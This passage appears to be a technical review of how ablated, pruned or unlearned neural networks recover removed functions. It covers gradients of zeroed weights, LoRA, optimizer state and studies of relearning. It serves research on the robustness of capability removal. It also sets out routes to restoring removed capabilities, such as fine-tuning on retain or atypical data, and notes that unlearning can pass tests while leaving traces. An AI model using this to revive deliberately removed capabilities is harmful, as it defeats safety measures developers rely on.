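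Code that zeroes only the weight matrices can leave such biases behind. *Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) describes how to delete a unit that has lost all its incoming weights. The method adds the unit's constant output, multiplied by each outgoing weight, to the biases of the next layer and then removes the outgoing weights. The network still computes the same function, and no active part of the unit remains.

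Batch normalization, which rescales each unit's sums across a batch of examples, can have a similar effect because it usually adds an adjustable shift that acts as a second bias. Evci and colleagues also warn that when all of a unit's inputs are zero, batch normalization can multiply the gradients enormously and change the weights abruptly.

### Gated layers

Many recent language models, including the Llama family, use gated units, which multiply two signals together:

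h = f(w₁·x)·(w₂·x)

The function f is usually SiLU, which resembles GELU and also has a slope of 0.5 at zero. The gradients are

∂L/∂v = g·f(w₁·x)·(w₂·x)

∂L/∂w₁ = g·v·f′(w₁·x)·(w₂·x)·x

∂L/∂w₂ = g·v·f(w₁·x)·x

If only w₁ is zero, with w₂ = 0.8 and v = 0.5, the gradient for w₁ is −1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.2 and the unit can recover. The unit can also recover if only w₂ or only v is zero. But if any two of the three are zero, all three gradients are zero.

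Clearing all the incoming weights therefore leaves a gated unit dead, because it loses both w₁ and w₂. A plain GELU unit starts rebuilding after the same change because it still has v. Llama's gated units also have no biases that could revive them.

### Optimizer state

The derivations so far assume that each step depends only on the current gradient. Most training software also uses past gradients. With momentum, for example, each weight has a running total u:

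u ← 0.9·u + ∂L/∂w

w ← w − η·u

If a developer zeroes a weight but leaves u at −1, the weight moves even when its gradient is zero. With a learning rate of 0.01, it rises by 0.009 on the first step and by about 0.09 in total, which can be enough to revive a fully zeroed unit. This matters mainly to a developer who ablates a model and continues the same training run, because someone who downloads the finished weights normally starts with no optimizer history.

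Clearing the history for only some weights can cause the opposite problem. The Adam optimizer divides a running average of each weight's gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about η per step. If a developer clears both averages late in training, Adam's usual settings make the next step about 0.1/√0.001, or 3.2, times as large. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) describes this problem in pruned language models, where newly trainable weights often receive excessively large updates because they have no history. The paper's method introduces these weights with a warm-up.

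Adam also narrows the gap between an intact feature and a reset one. As Dohare and colleagues point out, Adam limits each change to about the learning rate or a small multiple of it. On Adam's first step, gradients of −0.8 and −0.3 would both move v by about the same amount. After that step, the intact feature would contribute 2.7 times as much as the reset one, instead of seven times. Adam would still not move a unit that has no gradient and no past gradients.

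### Low-rank adapters

People often fine-tune large models with LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W_new = W + BA

B and A are thin matrices with far fewer entries than W. A starts with random values and B starts at zero, so the model is unchanged at first. Each entry of B and A affects many weights, so a weight in W_new can change even when its own gradient is zero.

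An adapter on a layer's outgoing weights can give a zeroed unit a nonzero outgoing weight even though that unit contributes nothing to the gradient. In the smallest such adapter, each hidden unit has one number in A and all the units share one number in B. A working unit has an output of 1 and an entry of 0.6 in A, while a fully zeroed unit has an output of 0 and an entry of 0.5. If the loss gradient at the output these weights feed into is g = −1, the gradient for B is −1 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = −0.6, all of it from the working unit. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 raises B from 0 to 0.06, so the zeroed unit's outgoing weight becomes 0.06 × 0.5 = 0.03.

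Whether this revives the zeroed unit depends on f. In a GELU unit, the new outgoing weight gives the incoming weight a gradient of −0.015, so training can rebuild the unit. A ReLU unit keeps outputting zero because its slope at zero is 0. A gated unit whose w₁ and w₂ are both zero does too. An adapter on the incoming weights doesn't revive either of these units, because each unit's row of B starts at zero and is updated only through that unit's gradient, which is also zero.

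Scattered zeros inside working units are easier to refill, since the LoRA update BA generally has no zeros. Zimmer and colleagues report that ordinary LoRA tends to learn values that cancel the effect of the zeros. To measure this, they retrained pruned models with LoRA and then set the pruned weights back to zero. For OPT-13B with half its weights pruned, average accuracy on a set of language tasks was 33.8% before retraining, 50.9% after LoRA and 47.4% after the zeros were restored, so about a fifth of the recovery depended on refilled weights. For LLaMA-2-7B, restoring the zeros lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points.

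Their alternative, MaskLoRA, applies the mask to BA throughout training, so the pruned weights stay at zero. It reached 49.7% on OPT-13B. *LoRS* (2025) describes other adapters of this kind. In a regrowth study, LoRA without a mask may refill weights that the experimenter meant to keep at zero, and checking only the frozen matrix W would not reveal it.

### Zeroed weights in working units

Pruning often removes scattered weights and leaves most units working. In a unit with several inputs, the gradient for the weight on input i is

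∂L/∂wᵢ = g·v·f′(z)·xᵢ

where z is the unit's whole sum. The formula does not require wᵢ to be nonzero. In the example above, a second input of 1 with a zeroed weight would give that weight a gradient of −0.5, the same as for the surviving one. Without a mask, training would start to refill it at once.

A study of unlearning in pruned networks seems at first to contradict this. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Right to be Forgotten in Pruning*, wanted to remove the influence of deleted data on the choice of which weights to prune. They found that zeroed weights remained unchanged under most unlearning algorithms, so the set of pruned weights also stayed the same. Their solution, which they call un-pruning, repeats the following steps:

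1. Give the pruned weights new nonzero values.
2. Run an unlearning algorithm on the full network.
3. Keep a share of the restored weights with the largest magnitudes and set the others back to zero.

At the end, they prune the network back to its original number of nonzero weights.

The weights may have stayed at zero because of a mask. Xiao and colleagues say that pruned weights are frozen during training, and their update formula multiplies each new value by the mask, which would hold the weights at zero whatever their gradients were. Where pruning removed whole units or channels, the derivation for fully zeroed units could also explain the zeros. The study does not separate these two explanations, so it confirms that zeros can persist but does not show that scattered zeros lack gradients.

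In the same study, restoring emptied weights to the values they had before training gave a pattern closer to that of a network retrained and pruned without the deleted data than new random values did. But filling the weights with nonzero values did not guarantee much change. With 40% of its weights removed, the original pruned model scored 19.06 on a measure of the difference from that retrained network. After un-pruning, four of the six unlearning algorithms still scored between 19.03 and 19.06.

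### Predicting which weights will return

Sparse training, which keeps most of a network's weights at zero throughout training, uses gradients to decide which zeroed weights to bring back. Evci, Gale and colleagues (2019), in *Rigging the Lottery*, introduced the rule in a method called RigL. It starts with a random set of active weights and trains only those. Every 100 steps, in each layer, it does the following:

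1. It drops the active weights closest to zero, at first 30% of them and a smaller share as training continues.
2. It computes the gradient for all the inactive weights, including those it has just dropped.
3. It activates the ones with the largest gradients, in the same number as it dropped, and starts them at zero.

Evci and colleagues expect the new weights to reduce the loss fastest because they have the largest gradients. Starting these weights at random values, or at small values along the gradient, did not improve the results over starting them at zero. This supports the derivation above, since the method would fail if zeroed weights in working units could not move.

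The table shows the accuracy of a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet with RigL and with an earlier method that brings weights back at random. With no weights removed, the classifier reached 76.8%.

| Method | 80% of weights at zero | 90% of weights at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of active weights | 70.6% | 65.8% |
| Random regrowth | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| RigL | 74.6% | 72.0% |

The gradient of a zeroed weight therefore helps indicate whether restoring that weight would help the network. The same calculation could predict regrowth after an ablation. A developer would run the ablated model on data that someone might later use for fine-tuning, compute the gradient for each zeroed weight without updating anything, and rank the weights by the size of their gradients. Training an unmasked copy would show whether the highest-ranked weights grew most. Evci and colleagues did not try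 this on removed capabilities.

The gradient of a single connection is the sending unit's output multiplied by the loss gradient at the receiving unit, averaged over the examples. A zeroed connection therefore ranks high if the sending unit is active when a change at the receiving unit would lower the loss. Learning is likely to happen there, but the new weight might serve a different function from the old one.

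The ranking also covers only the first step. All of a fully zeroed unit's connections score zero, even though a surviving bias elsewhere in the calculation, leftover momentum or an adapter could later revive the unit. A disconnected unit is easier to misjudge because its outgoing weight ranks high, but the score doesn't reflect the old feature still stored in its incoming weights.

Pasande, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparsity Breaks Connectivity*, studied networks with at least 99% of their weights at zero. Repeated pruning and regrowth tended to destroy the paths from input to output, and performance fell sharply when regrowth was random. They improved the procedure by favouring new connections that would lie on a working path. Most ablations remove far less of a network, but clearing connected units in neighbouring layers can create the same problem locally. A connection between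 two fully zeroed ReLU units receives no signal and no gradient, so gradient descent has to rebuild the function elsewhere.

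## Where a lost function returns after ablation and retraining

Experiments have found that when an ablated network is retrained, the lost function can return to the units that carried it before (reuse) or move to other units (reallocation). Gradients alone cannot show where the function will end up, so researchers have to retrain the network and then examine its units.

### Half the units removed from small language models

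Lo and colleagues also tested two text-generating models, DistilGPT2 (82 million weights) and GPT-2, in the same study as the DistilBERT experiment described earlier. They give GPT-2's size as 1.5 billion weights, but that version has 48 layers and their results cover only 12, which matches the smallest GPT-2. They trained each model for three epochs on the same task, which covers four kinds of name.

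To choose which units to remove, they scored every unit in a model by

r = |average output on place names − average output on other words|

and ranked the units by r. They then divided the ranking into groups of 100 and gave each group a saliency score, with 1.0 for the top group and lower scores further down. After zeroing the top half, they ranked the units again at intervals during retraining.

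The table shows the models' F1 scores, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of names a model found with the share of its answers that were correct. The last column is a control in which Lo and colleagues zeroed the same number of units at random.

| Stage | DistilBERT, place-name units | DistilGPT2, place-name units | DistilGPT2, random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
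| After ablation | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
| 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| 4 epochs | 0.924 | 0.472 | 0.402 |
| 6 epochs | 0.926 | 0.495 | 0.436 |
| 8 epochs | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT regained almost 98% of its lost score in two epochs of retraining and improved only slightly after that. In one run, Lo and colleagues also measured the score for place names separately. It fell from 0.959 to 0.049, then recovered to 0.941 after two epochs.

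The ablation was much less selective than intended. The scores in the table cover all four kinds of name, so a model that had lost only place names should still have scored well on the others. When Lo and colleagues instead zeroed the units most responsive to people's names, DistilBERT's overall score fell to 0.037, almost the same as after the place-name ablation. Zeroing half the units apparently disabled the model generally, so its recovery is weak evidence of how a single concept returns.

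The random control also fits poorly with the study's interpretation. Random ablation halved DistilGPT2's score, while ablating the place-name units lowered it by only about a tenth, so the supposedly important units seem to have mattered less than randomly chosen ones. Lo and colleagues cite the slower recovery after random ablation as evidence that rapid recovery is specific to concept units. But the randomly ablated model had far more to regain, and it gained more in the first two epochs (0.111 against 0.069). The study has no random control for DistilBERT, the model with the dramatic loss.

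DistilGPT2 also scored higher at the end of retraining than before the ablation. It had trained for only three epochs before the ablation, so another eight would probably have improved an intact copy too. Lo and colleagues do not report results for such a copy, which makes it difficult to separate recovery from ordinary further learning.

### The shift toward earlier layers

To locate the returned concept, Lo and colleagues counted the units with a saliency above 0.5 in each layer, adjusting for how many units remained after ablation. The table shows how these salient units were distributed across DistilBERT's layers, where layer 0 is the embedding layer.

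| Layer | Before ablation | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.3% | 9.0% |
| 1 | 11.4% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 16.3% |
| 3 | 11.4% | 16.3% |
| 4 | 13.5% | 20.1% |
| 5 | 19.0% | 16.0% |
| 6 | 22.1% | 9.0% |

The largest share moved from layer 6 to layer 4. Lo and colleagues conclude that the concept moved to earlier layers, although the later layers did not lose it. In the test with people's names, the surviving units in layer 6 still had the highest average saliency after retraining, at 0.87, against 0.80 in layers 4 and 5 and 0.76 in layer 3. In the place-name test, units in the middle layers often responded to ambiguous words such as "Quincy", which is a city and a person's name, while units in the last layers responded more consistently to places alone.

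Saliency is a rank, so its average over all units must stay near 0.5, and the surviving units can average about 0.8 only if the zeroed units fill the bottom of the ranking. Lo and colleagues also mark the pruned units as not activating in a diagram of this model before and after retraining. The concept therefore seems to have returned through reallocation to the surviving units, with little or no contribution from the zeroed ones.

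The evidence for a shift to earlier layers is weaker in the other two models. In GPT-2, the last layer's share of salient units rose instead, from 0.8% to 11.2%. The DistilGPT2 figures conflict. The last layer's share fell from 25.8% to 7.8% in the place-name experiment but rose from 7.0% to 28.3% in the random control. Both experiments started from the same kind of intact model, so their "before" figures should be similar. Instead, the "before" figures in each resemble the "after" figures in the other, so one table may have its columns in the wrong order. If the error is in the control, random ablation produced the same shift as targeted ablation. If it is in the place-name experiment, the concept moved toward the last layer.

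### Primed units

Lo and colleagues use the term primed for units that already responded to similar words. To test whether the concept tended to return to such units, they listed the five words that most strongly activated a unit before ablation and the five that did so after retraining. They converted the words into vectors, using a tool that gives words with similar meanings similar vectors, and averaged each list. The unit's similarity score is

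similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a and b are the two average vectors. A score of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction, and the researchers treat anything above 0.5 as a meaningful relationship.

In DistilBERT, units with high saliency after retraining also tended to have high similarity. One unit in layer 5 originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian", among other words. After two epochs of retraining, its top five words included "Palestinian", "Maltese" and "Damascus". After eight, the list included "Bronze" and "Egyptian" as well as "Maltese" and "Malaysian", so the unit had combined its old responses with the returning concept.

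Other results fit the idea less well. Of the five most salient units after two epochs, one had previously responded to numbers and the words "Homer" and "Says", and another to surnames such as Wilcox and Peterson. In the test with people's names, average similarity fell steadily from 0.56 in layer 1 to 0.04 in layer 6. Layer 6 also had the highest saliency, so the returned concept was strongest where the units' responses had changed most. In DistilGPT2, most units scored above 0.5 whether or not they had relearned the concept.

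Lo and colleagues are cautious about this link because both scores varied widely among the units that relearned the concept. A stronger test would disable the units that look primed, then retrain the network and measure whether the concept returns more slowly than after disabling other surviving units.

### Face units disabled throughout retraining

The simplest way to test whether a network can recover without its original units is to keep them disabled. Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, did this with VGG16, an image network that could recognize 1,714 people's faces and 423 categories of object. Its convolutional layers are made of filters, each of which detects one pattern across the whole image. They defined the face units as the 20% of filters in the last convolutional layer whose removal most harmed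 face recognition, and chose a separate set of object units in the same way.

Disabling the face units lowered accuracy on faces from 92.54% to 30.45%. Miao and Dobs then retrained the network, either disabling the face units only at the start, so that training could restore them, or keeping them disabled throughout. Face accuracy returned to its original level or higher in both cases, as long as the retraining included faces. The network recovered on both tasks even when the face units and the object units stayed disabled.

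This is the most direct evidence that a network can regain a function without using the freed units. The researchers also chose the units by how much damage removing them caused, which avoids a problem with the DistilBERT study.

Networks often reused the old units when these were available. After retraining, Miao and Dobs disabled the original units a second time. A large loss of accuracy would mean that the network depended on them again. Disabling the object units reduced accuracy about as much as it had in the original network, whether retraining covered objects alone or both objects and faces. Face units regained more of their importance when the network retrained on both tasks than when it retrained on faces alone.

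Miao and Dobs suggest that networks reuse old units when the task is hard or when tasks compete for units. Object recognition was the harder task, with an original accuracy of 52.34%, so rebuilding the old object units may have been the fastest way to recover performance. Two tasks in one network are too few to confirm this explanation.

It is also unclear how much knowledge the reused units kept, because the paper does not specify which of their weights the ablation cleared. It must have left some, because VGG16 uses ReLU units, which cannot relearn once all their weights are zero. If the reused units kept their incoming weights, training only had to reconnect their outputs.

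Miao and Dobs also tested whether face recognition had taken over the object units. After retraining the network with its face units permanently disabled, they disabled the object units as well. Object accuracy fell by about as much as it would have in the original network, and they conclude that the network had not recycled those units. The result shows that the object units kept their old function, but face accuracy after the same ablation would better measure whether face recognition had come to depend on them too.

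The ablation affected only one layer of VGG16. The 12 convolutional layers before it had already been trained on faces and could still change during retraining. Miao and Dobs did not identify the units that took over, so the recovered function may depend on a new set of specialized units or on small changes across the network. They also report accuracy at the end of retraining but not how quickly it rose, so the freed units could still have sped up recovery even though they were not necessary for it.

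### Why other units can take over

Reallocation works partly because the units a researcher selects rarely carry out the whole function. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads in several language models. An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text, and an induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and helps predict that the same continuation will follow. Ablating the five strongest induction heads in each model removed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the benefit of this ability. In Pythia-2.8B, a group of 443 of the 1,024 heads accounted for 97.1% of the benefit, while ablating an equal number of the other heads removed only 2.9%. A developer who ablated only the top five would leave many of the contributing heads in place.

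A network may also form new connections. *Network Plasticity as Bayesian Inference* (2015) describes a simulated network of spiking units, which communicate through brief pulses and adjust their connections without labels or rewards. The experiment removed all 2,936 connections between the hidden units and prevented them from regrowing. Over about two hours of further activity, 294 new connections, a tenth of the number removed, formed elsewhere among those units, and the network could reconstruct images again.

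Recovery is more limited if training can change only the output layer. *Cortico-cerebellar modularity as an architectural inductive bias for efficient temporal learning* (2026) disabled one pathway of a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step), then retrained only the output layer. Performance partly returned on a task that required matching a stimulus to an earlier one, but stayed close to chance on a task that required judging whether a count was odd or even. The remaining internal signals did not contain what the output layer needed, so some inner weights would also have had to change.

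### Repairing the damage from one missing weight

Reallocation can occur even within a single row of a weight matrix. In *Superweight surgery*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an independent researcher zeroed one weight in an early layer of OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. Perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 17.4 to 2,884, and the model repeated the same few words.

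The researcher then froze the model and trained an adjustment to the row that contained the missing weight. The adjustment trained for 400 steps to reproduce the intact model's outputs. Perplexity fell to 25.2. Measured by the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, the repair removed 92.7% of the damage:

(7.97 − 3.23) / (7.97 − 2.86) ≈ 0.927

Training changed many entries in the row instead of restoring only the missing weight, and keeping only the 16 largest changes made the model much worse. This fits the gradient formula for weights in working units.

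The post also cites a cosine similarity of only 0.13 between the adjustment and the original row as evidence that the repair is new. But even a perfect restoration could have a similarity well below 1, because it would change only one entry, while the original row has many nonzero entries. The test with the 16 largest changes is better evidence that the repair was spread out.

The experiment was small, using one model, one deleted weight and about 16 hours of work on a laptop. It also used the intact model as a teacher, which someone trying to restore a removed capability may not have. The missing weight supported language in general, so its repair is better evidence of how training works around damage than of how a particular skill returns.

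### When the original mechanism comes back

In some networks, the old components resume their functions almost exactly. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, studied how the smallest GPT-2 model completes sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to". The right answer is Rebecca, the name that appears only once. Earlier research had traced this skill to a circuit, a small set of attention heads that work together. Some heads, called name movers, copy a name to the output, and others steer the name movers away from the repeated name.

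Chhabra and colleagues damaged the circuit by fine-tuning the model on 6,360 sentences with wrong endings. In one dataset, the last word was a repeated name, as in "Mark gave flowers to Mark." Before this training, the model scored the right name an average of 3.55 higher than the repeated name. After five epochs, it scored the right name 11.06 lower. In another dataset, the last word was a random name that did not appear earlier in the sentence.

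They then fine-tuned each damaged model on correct sentences. Performance returned, and the original heads regained their functions. One of the main name movers, head 9 in layer 9, had lost its ability to copy the right name and regained it in a stronger form. The circuits the researchers found after retraining accounted for 95% and 96% of the models' performance on the task.

*Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* reports the same pattern in a second task, in which the model completes a sentence about a war that began in a given year and must choose a later year for its end. Three epochs of training on correct data restored both an attention head that had dropped out of the circuit and the original function of a later component.

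This is weaker evidence for reuse after ablation than it appears, because Chhabra and colleagues damaged the model with many small weight changes at a low learning rate, without zeroing any weights. This may have left the old heads close to their original state. After three epochs of training on random names, the model still gave the right name a slightly higher score in one example, 21.70 against 21.40 for the next name. The skill was at least partly suppressed rather than erased, so reversing the recent changes was probably the easiest way to recover it.

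Correct training data also strengthens this circuit in an undamaged model. Three epochs on the correct sentences raised the intact model's average lead for the right name from 3.55 to 11.56. The damage therefore did not cause the extra strength of the returned heads.

Zeroing the heads might have given a different result, because GPT-2 has backup name movers that take over the copying when the main ones stop working, even without further training. Fine-tuning can make such a change permanent. When Chhabra and colleagues trained the intact model on correct sentences, one backup head became a regular name mover, and its direct contribution to the answer rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Retraining a model after ablating its main name movers could therefore reallocate the copying to backup heads.

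### Networks that did not recover

One recent study seems to contradict the evidence that networks can work around missing parts. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) use "neuron" to mean a single weight. They trained three image classifiers: LeNet, an early and very small design, and the deeper ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They ranked each network's weights by absolute size, divided the ranking into tenths, and removed one tenth at a time. A permanent mask held the removed weights at zero while the rest of the network retrained for 20 epochs.

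The networks recovered after losing any tenth of their weights except the largest tenth. Without that tenth, both ResNets fell to about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and stayed there. (The paper's abstract reports a smaller drop, to 10–20% below the original accuracy.) LeNet also lost accuracy permanently but stayed above chance. When Chen, Yin and colleagues divided the top tenth into smaller bands, they found that nearly all the permanent damage to the ResNets came from removing a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. The ResNets recovered almost fully after losing any of the other bands.

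The researchers warn that removing so many large weights may leave the network with too little capacity. Their results make this unlikely as the main cause, because the networks recovered after losing any other tenth of their weights. Twenty epochs should also have been enough for some improvement, since even a new ResNet does better than chance on CIFAR-10 after a single epoch. Accuracy that stays at chance suggests that information about the image no longer reaches the output.

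One possible explanation is batch normalization, which multiplies each channel (the output of one filter) by an adjustable scale. The scale usually starts at 1, far above the size of a typical filter weight. A standard ResNet-18 has 4,800 of these scales among about 11 million weights, or 0.04%, and ResNet-50 has 26,560 among about 23.5 million, or 0.11%. If the ranking included the scales, most of them would fall in or near the top 0.1%, where the permanent damage occurred. Holding all the scales in a layer at zero makes the layer's output identical for every image, so retraining the later layers could not teach them to tell images apart. LeNet usually has no batch normalization, which would explain why it stayed above chance.

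It is uncertain whether this happened. Chen, Yin and colleagues define the ranked weights as filter entries and exclude biases, but do not mention the scales. Common software labels both the scales and the filter entries "weight", so a program can easily include the scales by accident.

Ranking weights across the whole network could cause similar damage without the scales. Typical weight sizes differ between layers, so the largest weights may be concentrated in a few small layers. Removing them could nearly empty one of those layers and break the path from input to output, as in the extremely sparse networks that Pasande and colleagues studied.

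The random control does not settle the matter either. Chen, Yin and colleagues write that accuracy was stuck at the "random-ablation baseline" after the largest tenth of the weights was removed, but they give no figure for that baseline. If removing a random tenth did as much harm, the largest weights were not special.

On either explanation, the network failed to recover from losing weights that it needs for every task. Size is also a poor guide to which weights matter most for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, only slightly more than 25% of the largest tenth of weights were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy. Miao and Dobs selected units within one layer by their effect on one task, which left the rest of the network intact and able to adapt. Removing a capability selectively should usually do the same. Repeating the ResNet experiment without ablating the batch normalization scales, and with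 a limit on how much of any layer is removed, would show whether any group of large filter weights is irreplaceable.

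## Traces in the remaining weights that speed relearning

Researchers often call the knowledge left in a damaged network's remaining weights a trace. The idea that traces speed relearning dates from 1986, when Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski retrained a damaged network on some of the items it had learned and found that it also improved on the items left out of the retraining.

### Words left out of retraining

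Plaut's *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks* (1992) studied this effect in a network that models reading. The network receives the spelling of one of 40 short words and produces its meaning as a set of features across 68 output units. A middle layer converts the spelling into a rough meaning, which a loop of "clean-up" units then corrects. Plaut removed connections either in the clean-up loop or near the input, then retrained the network on half of the words.

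| | Damage in the clean-up loop | Damage near the input |
|---|---|---|
| Connections removed | 50% | 30% |
| Accuracy after the damage | about 20% | about 20% |
| Passes needed for retrained words to exceed 90% | under 20 | over 40 |
| Final accuracy on words left out | 68% | no improvement |

Plaut attributes the difference to whether the words need similar weight changes. Words with similar meanings need similar corrections in the clean-up loop, so a change that helps one word tends to help others. Connections near the input need separate changes for each word because spelling does not predict meaning, so relearning one word there does not help the network relearn others.

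In a second simulation with 100 artificial words, retraining on words with unusual meanings for their category helped the words left out of retraining more than retraining on typical ones did. Plaut compares the words to points scattered around a center. The average of the outlying points lies close to the center, but the average of the central points is far from the outliers. Plaut (1996), a longer article with the same main title, reports the same result. Retraining on unusual examples might therefore restore a removed capability better than retraining on typical ones.

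Improvement on items left out of retraining may come from generalization rather than a trace, because a new network trained on the same examples might handle them too. *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998) distinguishes generalization from recovery, which depends on the original learning. In networks with hidden units, recovery occurred even without generalization, and it was greater when retraining moved the weights further back toward their original values.

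### Why relearning one item can restore another

Networks usually store knowledge in distributed form, with each item depending on many weights and each weight contributing to many items. Correcting the weights for one item can therefore correct them for others.

For example, a network with two weights might have an output of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Item A requires an output of 1 for the input (1, 0), and item B requires 1.4 for the input (0.6, 0.8). The weights (1, 1) satisfy both. If damage changes the weights to (0.5, 0.4), the output for A falls to 0.5 and the output for B to 0.62. Retraining on B alone moves the weights in the direction of B's input until they reach (0.968, 1.024), where B's output is correct. The output for A is then 0.968, so A has almost recovered without any training on it.

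In such a small network, this depends on chance. If the damage had left the weights at (1, 0.4), item A would still have been correct, and retraining on B would have raised A's output to 1.288, making it incorrect. Stone and Jupp (2007), in *Free-Lunch Learning*, calculated that relearning one random item improves performance on the other 68% of the time in a two-weight network. They also proved that this probability approaches 100% as the network grows, if the number of items grows in proportion.

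The average size of the recovery follows from the geometry. In a linear network with n weights, each relearned item corrects the weights in one direction. Relearning n₂ items corrects n₂ of the n directions, so if the damage is random, the squared error on the items left out falls by an average share of

n₂ / n

Relearning 90 items removes 90% of the error on the other items in a network with 100 weights, but only 9% in a network with 1,000. Spare weights therefore reduce the recovery, and Stone and Jupp conclude that pruning them would increase it. They also prove that relearning old items helps recovery more, on average, than learning new ones.

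This result does not support the idea that freed capacity speeds regrowth, but ablation, unlike random damage, leaves the surviving weights at their original values. If a mask keeps the ablated weights at zero, training can fit the relearned items only by moving the surviving weights away from those values, which can harm the items left out of retraining. This may have happened when Plaut damaged a network near the input. Accuracy on the words left out fell slightly, but the drop was not statistically significant.

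Even training on unrelated data can briefly restore some lost performance. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained a network on 100 pairs of patterns, disturbed its weights, and then trained it on five new pairs. They repeated this 380 times with different pairs or disturbances. When they had disturbed the weights by training on other patterns, performance on the original pairs improved in 63% of runs after one pass through the new data, but in fewer than half after the fifth pass. When they had used random noise, the share was 65% after one pass and stayed above half for all 50 passes.

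Harvey and Stone's explanation is also geometric. Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles. Let r be the distance from the original weights to the disturbed ones, and d the distance from the original weights to those that suit the new task. When training has covered a share t of the way to the new task's weights, the squared distance from the original weights is about

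(1 − t)²r² + t²d²

With r = 1 and d = 3, this falls from 1 to 0.9 at t = 0.1 and returns to 1 at t = 0.2. The weights pass slightly closer to their original position on the way to a different one. Harvey and Stone reported how often performance improved but not by how much, and the geometry suggests that the gains were small.

### Copying the outputs of a never-trained baseline

Many unlearning methods try to make a model behave as if it had never seen the data it is meant to forget. Lee and colleagues tested whether a model that achieved this would also resist relearning. They trained a language model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a baseline of the same design on the English alone. In a second version, they trained the model on all four arithmetic operations and the baseline on only addition and subtraction.

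They then trained the bilingual model to reproduce the baseline's outputs on both English and Korean text. The loss measured the difference between the two models' probabilities for the next token, and it fell almost to zero. A randomly initialized model learned to copy the baseline in the same way.

Finally, Lee and colleagues trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps. They tried several learning rates and compared the fastest recovery at each point, since someone trying to restore the capability would choose the best setting. The copy that started as the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the baseline learned it. The copy that started from random weights took about as long as the baseline. The pattern was the same for arithmetic and at every learning rate.

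The two copies gave almost identical outputs before relearning, so the difference must come from something in the weights that did not show in those outputs. An unlearning method can fully pass the usual tests and still leave a strong trace. Lee and colleagues did not zero or reset any part of the bilingual model, so fast relearning does not require freed capacity.

The experiment does not show how specific the trace was. A model trained on two languages might learn any new language faster than one trained only on English. Training both models on a third language would have tested this.

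### Recovery without any forget data

Siddiqui and colleagues made image classifiers unlearn certain images, then fine-tuned them on the retain data alone. The classifiers regained nearly all the forgotten images. Generalization cannot explain this, because a model retrained from scratch did not improve on those images when given the same retain data.

The result depends on which images the developer tries to remove. The forget set contained 500 atypical photographs of airplanes, chosen because classifiers tend to misidentify them unless trained on them. A classifier can recognize typical photographs it has never seen, so trying to remove those would leave nothing to measure. Siddiqui and colleagues also tested 500 atypical images drawn from all ten classes. Many unlearned models again returned to nearly 100% accuracy, while the retrained model's accuracy remained very low.

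Ten epochs at a low learning rate were enough for recovery. The recovery was too large and lasting to resemble the brief improvements Harvey and Stone found. It was weaker when Siddiqui and colleagues replaced the retain images with test images the model had never seen. The original weights had fitted the retain and forget images together, so training on the retain images may pull the weights back toward that joint solution.

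Siddiqui and colleagues also tried quantization, which rounds weights to fewer digits and can restore unlearned knowledge in large language models. In their smaller image classifiers, quantization failed and only training brought the knowledge back. They suggest that quantization can work in very large models because unlearning changes each weight so little that rounding can return it to its old value.

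### Weight distance and linear mode connectivity

To explain why some unlearning methods resisted relearning better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues compared each unlearned model with the original. Their better predictor was the L2 distance between the two sets of weights:

distance = √Σ(θ_unlearned − θ_original)²

Methods that changed only the model's outputs or internal signals moved the weights a short distance and were easy to reverse. Methods that also penalized large weights moved them further and were harder to reverse.

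The other predictor, linear mode connectivity, concerns the models that lie between the two. The researchers mixed the weights in different proportions,

θ_mixed = (1 − m)·θ_original + m·θ_unlearned

and measured accuracy as m rose from 0 to 1. If accuracy remains high throughout, the models are linearly connected. If it collapses partway, a barrier separates them. A barrier separated the original model from the one retrained from scratch. There was none between the original and a model unlearned with SCRUB, a method that pushes outputs on the forget data away from the original outputs, and this model relearned easily.

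Siddiqui and colleagues built three methods on these findings:

- Weight Distortion adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to every weight and then fine-tunes the model on retain data.
- Weight Dist Reg trains on retain data while directly rewarding distance from the original weights.
- Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning, or CBFT, trains on retain data while raising the loss at the midpoint between the original and current weights, which creates a barrier.

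Weight Distortion and Weight Dist Reg resisted relearning much better than the earlier methods. CBFT was less effective. It created a larger barrier than other methods but moved the weights a relatively short distance, which is why Siddiqui and colleagues consider distance a more reliable predictor of resistance than barrier size. The extra distance also lowered accuracy on new images, which was lowest in the most resistant models.

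Neither measure proves that a trace is gone. Swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the network's weights away from the original ones, but the network still computes exactly the same function and would relearn at exactly the same speed. Swapping many units could also create a barrier. Distance is useful for comparing methods that were not designed to increase it artificially, but a relearning test is still necessary.

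An ablated model's distance from the original depends only on the size of the deleted weights, because the others don't change. Zeroing a few small weights keeps the model close to the original, even if those weights were essential for one capability.

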